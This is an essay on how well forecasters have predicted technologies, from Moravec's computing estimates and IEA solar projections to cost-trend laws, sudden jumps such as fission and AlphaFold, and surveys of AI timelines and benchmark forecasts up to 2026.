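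In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003. By 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could match it, at least on the kinds of calculation it was designed for. The first hardware forecast was right, and the second was too cautious by more than a decade.

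Moravec's two dates were less accurate as forecasts of AI, but still more accurate than the pioneers' dates. Nobody had human-level AI in 2010, seven years after the supercomputer arrived. General-purpose systems became impressive in the 2020s, between his two dates, but companies used warehouses full of chips to train them, because learning takes far more computation than he estimated was needed to run a brain.

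A large error in the starting estimate changes this method's forecast relatively little. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and a brain needs ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, the date is only 6.6 years later. The method's weakness is its assumption that capable software will follow once the hardware exists. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", achieving something through more work and money, from "insight", having a new idea. People can forecast grind reasonably well, as with Moore's law. Their example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, because nobody could sensibly predict when it will be solved. A hardware forecast is reliable only if AI needs no new insights, and most people who made such forecasts never argued that this was so. Moravec's dates are easier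 to defend as estimates of when hardware would stop being the obstacle.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The dates varied so widely that experts often differed by fifty years.

Just over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years lets researchers make their work seem relevant without risking embarrassment until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala consider the cluster only weak evidence that experts favour that range.

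They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years before or after the estimated death, so the data did not support the idea.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and their predicted waiting times covered much the same range as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that newer predictions may therefore suffer from the same biases. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a prediction of "twenty years" would have been badly wrong in 1965 but could turn out roughly right if made in 2010.

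The 95 predictions are also less independent than they appear. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one blogger's questions in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who built the database worked for an institute with close ties to the futurists, so they may have found the futurists' predictions more easily than other people's. The surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 avoid this problem because their organizers choose whom to ask.

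The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. That entry covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who used a model or an argument counted as a non-expert.

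Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding resulted from an error, but they had already repeated it in their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
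| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, though the numbers in each group are small. The AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table can't show which group was more accurate. Grace's correction doesn't show that experts predict well, because their dates still differ by decades and most of them must be wrong.

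## Steady trends and sudden thresholds: technologies that came early

The AI pioneers and the fusion planners mostly expected too much too soon, but forecasters have also expected too little. Some technologies, such as solar panels, improve on a measure like price by a similar percentage year after year, while forecasters keep expecting the improvement to slow. Other technologies are not useful until some quantity crosses a threshold, and few people outside the field track that quantity. Nuclear fission, for example, went from a laboratory discovery to a working reactor in four years.

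### Solar power and the flat line

For most of this century, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has projected far too little solar power in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), by Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, covers the outlooks of 2002 to 2010. The German broadcaster DW compared the 2010 outlook with what countries had built seven years later. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer made a more recent comparison in pv magazine, covering the outlooks from 1993 to 2022.

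| Outlook | Solar capacity in the IEA's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 gigawatts added in 2015 | 50 gigawatts added |
| 2010 | About 85 gigawatts in total by 2017 | About 400 gigawatts |
| 2022, most ambitious scenario | Additions peak at 657 gigawatts a year, in 2040 | 593 gigawatts added in 2024 |

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey uses a well-known graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra to describe the pattern in these errors. Each outlook projected that yearly installations would stay at about their current level. When installations grew, the IEA raised its starting point to match and then drew another nearly flat line. As with slippage, the same error recurred at each revision, but in the opposite direction.

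The IEA has a partial defence, because these are scenarios, not forecasts. Pielke explains in *Hits and Misses* that some of them follow from current policies, while others show how the world could reach a climate goal. A scenario based on current policies will miss any growth that later policies cause. But solar also outgrew the scenarios that assumed strong climate action, so missing policies can't be the whole explanation. Nor was the IEA generally pessimistic about new technology, since nuclear power fell short of the same scenarios and the current-policy scenarios got total energy demand about right.

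The IEA has since raised its forecasts considerably. In December 2022 it expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). Its 2024 outlook projected that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

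Forecasters underestimated how fast the cost of solar would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, solar became about 80% cheaper, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

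Part of the reason was a modelling choice. Without constraints, many of these models projected implausibly fast solar installation as soon as solar became cheap, so modellers added limits on the speed of construction and "floor costs" that the price could never go below. Nobody had good evidence for where to set the limits, and solar's actual price repeatedly fell below the floors. Forecasters also had a social reason for caution. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years, even though solar's price had already fallen that fast.

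Extending a trend can fail too. In 2015, two researchers whose work on costs appears below noted that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate. It won't reach that share. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) projects that solar will supply about 12% of electricity in 2030, and electricity is only a fraction of all energy. According to the paper, a new technology's growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, and forecasters can't tell from early data where the curve will bend. Curves fitted too early tend to overshoot, while those fitted during a temporary slowdown tend to undershoot because many countries have later had another burst of growth. Solar's growth is still accelerating worldwide.

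The IEA's flat projections of solar installations were much too low, and the exponential trend was too high. Solar costs have been easier to extrapolate.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any technology whose cost changes by a fixed percentage each year:

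*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ *e*^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years since then, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years.

Wright's law, from a 1936 paper on aircraft by the engineer Theodore Wright, uses production instead of time:

*p* = *a x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units ever produced, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, every doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

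Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as total production, *x*, grows exponentially. If *x* grows as *e*^(*gt*), Wright's law makes the cost fall as *e*^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *μ* = −*bg*. By Way and colleagues' figures, solar output has grown by about 44% a year for thirty years, doubling about every 1.9 years. Costs have fallen by about 10% a year, or roughly 18% per doubling.

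Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. If solar production took ten years to double, Wright's law would make panels only 18% cheaper over that decade, while Moore's law would still make them about 65% cheaper. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because it allows for greater effort to speed up progress, though they acknowledge that production does not directly cause costs to fall. The two laws have been about equally accurate in tests on past data, because production of most improving technologies grows exponentially for decades.

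Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. Anyone who had put the IEA's installation forecasts into the formula would have predicted solar costs that were too high, even with the right value of *b*.

### How far can a cost trend be trusted?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to attach a reliable margin of error to Moore's law. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

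*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Each year the log cost changes by the usual amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*, whose typical size (standard deviation) is *K*. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials makes panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast price falls at the usual rate from that higher price, rather than returning to the old trend line.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last *m* yearly changes in log cost and assume that this average will continue. Their forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes *K*²*τ* to the expected squared error. The average of *m* noisy changes is also slightly wrong as an estimate of *μ*, and this mistake grows in proportion to the horizon, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Since *K* itself has to come from the same short record, the total needs a small correction:

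expected (error / *K*)² = [(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3)] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For a technology with *K* = 0.15, which is the value for solar panels, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | With 10 past changes | With 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 1.6 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | a factor of 2.1 | a factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | a factor of 3.7 | a factor of 2.4 |

A longer record of past data improves a five-year forecast only a little but a twenty-year forecast a great deal, because a small error in the trend grows the further ahead it is projected.

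Farmer and Lafond use the price of solar panels as an example. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the 33 yearly price changes up to then gave *μ* = −0.10. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The error formula gives (32/30) × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 27.5. Multiplying its square root, 5.2, by *K* gives 0.79 in log terms, or a factor of 2.2 either way, so the likely range is about $0.07 to $0.33 per watt.

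That range is too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula, real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the range to 5 to 42 cents and raises the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 from 1–2% to about 5%. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, partly because of a glut. Even extrapolating the trend gave too high a price for solar, though the error was within the expected margin.

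The test was a hindcast, in which a researcher picks a past year, hides the later data, and forecasts what came next. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each forecast used only the five most recent changes. Errors grew with the horizon about as the corrected formula predicts, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen the size of the correction to fit those errors.

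For horizons up to 11 years, they also found no significant tendency for costs to fall more slowly than the past trend. At longer horizons, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test. A modeller who assumed that solar's progress would drop from 10% a year to 2.6% was therefore expecting a departure from the usual pattern.

But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. They used each technology's whole record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising by about 14% a year in their data. Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies don't get cheaper after inflation. The hindcasts show that steady improvers usually keep improving, but not whether a young technology will become one.

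### The cost of reading a genome

DNA sequencing improved the fastest of the 53 technologies. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell by an average of 57% a year between 2001 and 2013, or about 24,000-fold in all. The fall was uneven, although people often cite sequencing alongside solar panels as an example of exponential progress. Its yearly shocks were typically 0.83 in log terms, over five times those for solar.

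The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, or 35% a year, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A year later it was about $340,000, because laboratories had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Someone extending the 2001–2007 trend would have predicted a cost of about $540,000 in 2013. The actual cost was about $5,000, roughly a hundredth of that.

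Here the steady trend gave a far too cautious forecast because it described a method that was about to be replaced. Engineers had been developing the new machines for years, but the machines did not affect the cost figures until laboratories adopted them. The institute was better placed to see the change coming. In 2004 it began funding research aimed at a $100,000 genome in five years and a $1,000 genome in ten. Laboratories met the first target on time and came close to the second in 2015. These were targets for research the institute was paying for, rather than independent forecasts.

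Farmer and Lafond's formula at least gives a wide margin of error for a technology like this. With twelve past changes and shocks of 0.83, the typical error five years ahead is a factor of 11. Progress did eventually slow, and a genome still cost about $500 in 2022. But forecasters who had predicted a slowdown since 2007 were right only after the price had fallen more than a thousandfold.

### Fission, from moonshine to a reactor

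In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and, by the usual account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first one in Chicago.

Rutherford was thinking of experiments that fired charged particles at nuclei. Nuclei repel such particles, so nearly all of them miss, and accelerating them takes far more energy than the few hits release. He was right that this would never produce useful power. But James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and nuclei don't repel neutrons, because neutrons have no charge. Szilard realised that if a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit further nuclei, and the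 process would sustain itself. The writer Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often make Rutherford's mistake. They show that one route is blocked and conclude that the goal is out of reach, although a technology needs only one route that works.

Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave this way. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found one in December 1938, when they split uranium. Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself then depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After a thousand generations, 100,000 initial fissions dwindle to about four if *k* is 0.99, but grow to about 2.1 billion if *k* is 1.01. A tiny increase in *k* from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns an inert pile of uranium and graphite into a reactor.

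Fermi's team could measure *k* in smaller piles that could not yet sustain a reaction. Their first measurement in 1941 gave 0.87, and by the summer of 1942 they had reached a value just above 1. The team could see the threshold approaching, much as fusion physicists can calculate how far they are from breakeven. Almost everyone else was surprised, because the work was secret and a pile at 0.87 produces nothing an outsider would notice.

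### Go, proteins and vaccines

Go is a board game with far more possible moves than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

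Coulom had supplied part of the solution himself in 2006, when he introduced a search method that plays out many games from a position, partly at random, and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. Within a few years, it raised programs from weak to strong amateur play. In late 2014, after his guess, two research groups showed that neural networks trained on expert games could often predict an expert's next move. DeepMind combined the two methods, improved its networks by having the program play itself, and ran the program on far more hardware than its rivals used. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce this until January, so outsiders had less than two months' warning.

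<br>

Biologists spent fifty years trying to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Since 1994, they have held a contest every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A score of about 90 out of 100 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored around 40 or less through 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on them in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all the proteins.

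Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel prize for work on the ribosome's structure, said that AlphaFold 2's advance in predicting protein structures came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. But he said so afterwards, and dated forecasts from before 2018 are hard to find. The result relied on a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had built up since 1971, and on cheap sequencing, which had provided millions of related proteins to compare. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these comparisons give clues about the protein's shape. Anyone following CASP, the field's prediction contest, could also have seen accuracy jump in 2018.

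The forecast for a Covid-19 vaccine was much closer. In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease scientist, said a vaccine would take a year to 18 months. Many experts thought this was optimistic, since the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later.

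That vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a viral protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found how to alter the molecule so that it provoked less inflammation. Other researchers had developed fatty particles to carry it into cells, and work on an earlier coronavirus had shown how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Moderna could therefore give its first trial dose in March 2020.

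A threshold explains only part of this speed. No regulator had approved a messenger RNA vaccine before, so few people could tell that the method was ready. The speed also depended on testing and manufacturing, which went quickly because governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, companies ran trial stages side by side, and the virus was spreading so widely that the trials soon had enough cases. Vaccine developers received the kind of funding that the fusion planners of 1976 requested but did not get.

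### Do the famous quotations show that experts can't see it coming?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers to argue that when eminent scientists call a technology impossible or distant, people have reason to doubt that it will arrive soon but should not bet their lives on that. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a stronger claim from the same cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that five years before important technologies arrive, they very often still seem decades away, even to the scientists closest to them.

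Yudkowsky's explanation is that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and not seeing how feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. He adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters judge from what they know themselves.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with much of this but went back to the quotations, partly by reading Ord's own footnotes.

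| Case | The usual story | The complication |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | He dismissed atomic power the day before Szilard saw how to get it | The dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way. Historians dispute the timing, and Rutherford may have been hiding a possible weapon |
| Fermi, 1939 | He called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", then built one | When asked what he meant, he said 10% |
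| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | He said flight was fifty years away, then flew in 1903 | The only source is his own speech in 1908. He may have been venting frustration, or improving the story |

Yudkowsky also attributes a later "fifty years" to Fermi, but says he has lost the citation.

Aird's more damaging objection is that people looking for embarrassing quotations from experts would find four whether experts are usually wrong or almost always right.

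One reader who didn't accept the complications replied to Aird that Rutherford's case is even worse if his own dismissal set off the discovery, since he could hardly have foreseen that. Another argued that Fermi's 10% estimate still shows how little he could know four years ahead. That is a fair point about how hard the forecast was, but one unlikely event doesn't show that Fermi was badly calibrated.

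The objections weaken Yudkowsky's claim more than Ord's. Yudkowsky says "very often", which is a claim about frequency that a handful of chosen examples can't support. Ord's claim requires only that a confident dismissal could be wrong, and Fermi's answer helps his case. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

### How often technology jumps

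The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Counting the jumps requires a search like this, which doesn't start from quotations.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. The group calls jumps that meet this test "robust".

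*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the previous trend, and five that jumped between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 appeared to jump at least ten years, but most were in trends too irregular to be sure. The jumps of more than a century include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts (2015) puts about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive.

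Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump. Grace had expected fewer, but she treats the 32% as an upper limit because the group chose trends that seemed likely to have jumps. On average, these jumps contributed 14% of a trend's total progress.

The size and frequency of jumps also depend heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosion, so the 7,000-year jump may disappear if the measure is cost. Trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. A shipbuilder can make one enormous ship if someone will pay for it. The *Great Eastern* of 1858, which lost money, was about 400 years ahead of its trend by one calculation.

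Some of these jumps were gradual progress that nobody was tracking with the right measure. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner. Aircraft became faster every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once, and they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

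Grace argues that people could have predicted the next big jump in the same way. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have worked out that the first missile with enough range would be far faster than any bomber. The Soviet Union tested that missile in 1957.

Superconductors were harder to predict. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that reached that limit, and within a year a related material passed 90 kelvin, about 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature then kept rising much faster than before. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She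 calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect further fast progress.

AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI and found no jump of more than ten years in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results, though the group had just two years of contest data to compare it with.

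## AI forecasts since 2016: when the usual error changed direction

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps, also surveys AI researchers. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Alexander scored their forecasts in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and counted six that were too optimistic and six that were too pessimistic. The researchers' median date for AI that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. Their forecasts were a clear improvement on those of AI's pioneers, which had mostly been too optimistic.

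Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. When Alexander scored it a year later, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the researchers' median dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

Scoring the survey in 2023 makes it look worse than it was, because its earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could yet have been late. But had they been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have happened before the dates by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which the researchers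 had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people asked when a hard problem will be solved choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, a slip rate of 0.5. If a researcher always says "about six years" and the event comes in 2023, the forecast made in 2016 will be about one year too early and the one made in 2022 about five years too late.

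The direction of the error also depended on the type of task. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, points out that the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language, including programming. Their most overoptimistic forecast was about the video game Angry Birds. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2023, but it didn't.

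Researchers' expectations for human-level AI barely changed until ChatGPT was released. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 group had but gave about the same dates for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They gave even odds to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

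Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance gave one 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The shift toward earlier dates seems real, since even 34 years was a shorter wait than the combined answer from 2022, but the exact year deserves little weight.

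### The best forecasters were also too slow

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, but even people with proven forecasting skill underestimated AI progress in a 2021 contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran the contest in the middle of that year, and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, the best model had scored about 7% when the benchmark came out. The superforecasters expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

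Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. His forecasts a year later were much better, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Four of these questions were about AI's results on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

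General caution about new technology can't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 ranged from 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes, but the actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends, though this was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that forecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress in another tournament, held on the forecasting site Metaculus with cash prizes for accuracy.

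Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* shows that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of comparable questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress where they differed. Economists and AI company staff gave similar answers, which is surprising given their reputations.

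The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, went out of date almost at once. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The section had only 15 problems at the time. The previous leaders had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so just four more correct answers made up the progress the median expert had expected to take until the end of 2030.

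### Todd's scorecard

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and later compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
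| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on it in 2030, but AI came within three points of that score more than three years early. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

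Revenue exceeded even the most aggressive scenario. *AI 2027*, whose overall pace Lifland and Kokotajlo found too fast, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected on revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies combined was $225 billion at the end of 2026.

In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts by one person are a small sample, but the panel's median forecasts for the same benchmarks were mostly further off than his.

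### A survey that got FrontierMath right

In another survey, forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, one of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people recruited by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, expecting 88% when the result was 81%.

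The respondents' large benchmark miss was on Cybench, which uses problems from professional hacking contests. They expected a score of 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations respondents gave. Some stressed how hard the problems were and didn't extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny.

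The FrontierMath forecast looks less impressive when earlier and later responses are separated. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast made before this announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before it came due.

| Who, and when | FrontierMath forecast | Best score |
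|---|---|---|
| Respondents who answered before o3, late 2024 | under 24% by the end of 2025 | 41% |
| All 421 respondents | 40% by the end of 2025 | 41% |
| Todd, after joining LEAP in August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Cotra, January 2026 | about 80% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |

Differences in what the forecasters knew can't explain the third row. Todd knew about o3 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the 421 respondents had expected for the end of 2025. Most of those respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, seventeen years before the date from Grace's much larger survey. A panel of established experts was likely to forecast lower scores.

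But survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same for accuracy as those who expected it later. Cotra, who came third, was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where she registered her forecast a week before the o3 announcement.

The forecast's horizon matters because the FrontierMath score more than doubled in the nine months after the survey ended in December 2025. Even Cotra's January 2026 estimate of about 80% was too low. A one-year horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the 2021 contest showed, but these respondents were lucky that many of them answered after one large jump and that their forecasts were scored before the next.

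### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI could solve a long-standing unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move.

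The forecast wait of about 29 years turned out to be 21 months. The 2023 survey had put the same milestone 27 years away, in about 2050, so the expected wait had stayed near thirty years while the date moved later. This is the pattern Alexander describes, and it appeared just before the problem was solved. The two figures may not be directly comparable, though, because researchers can average such answers in different ways.

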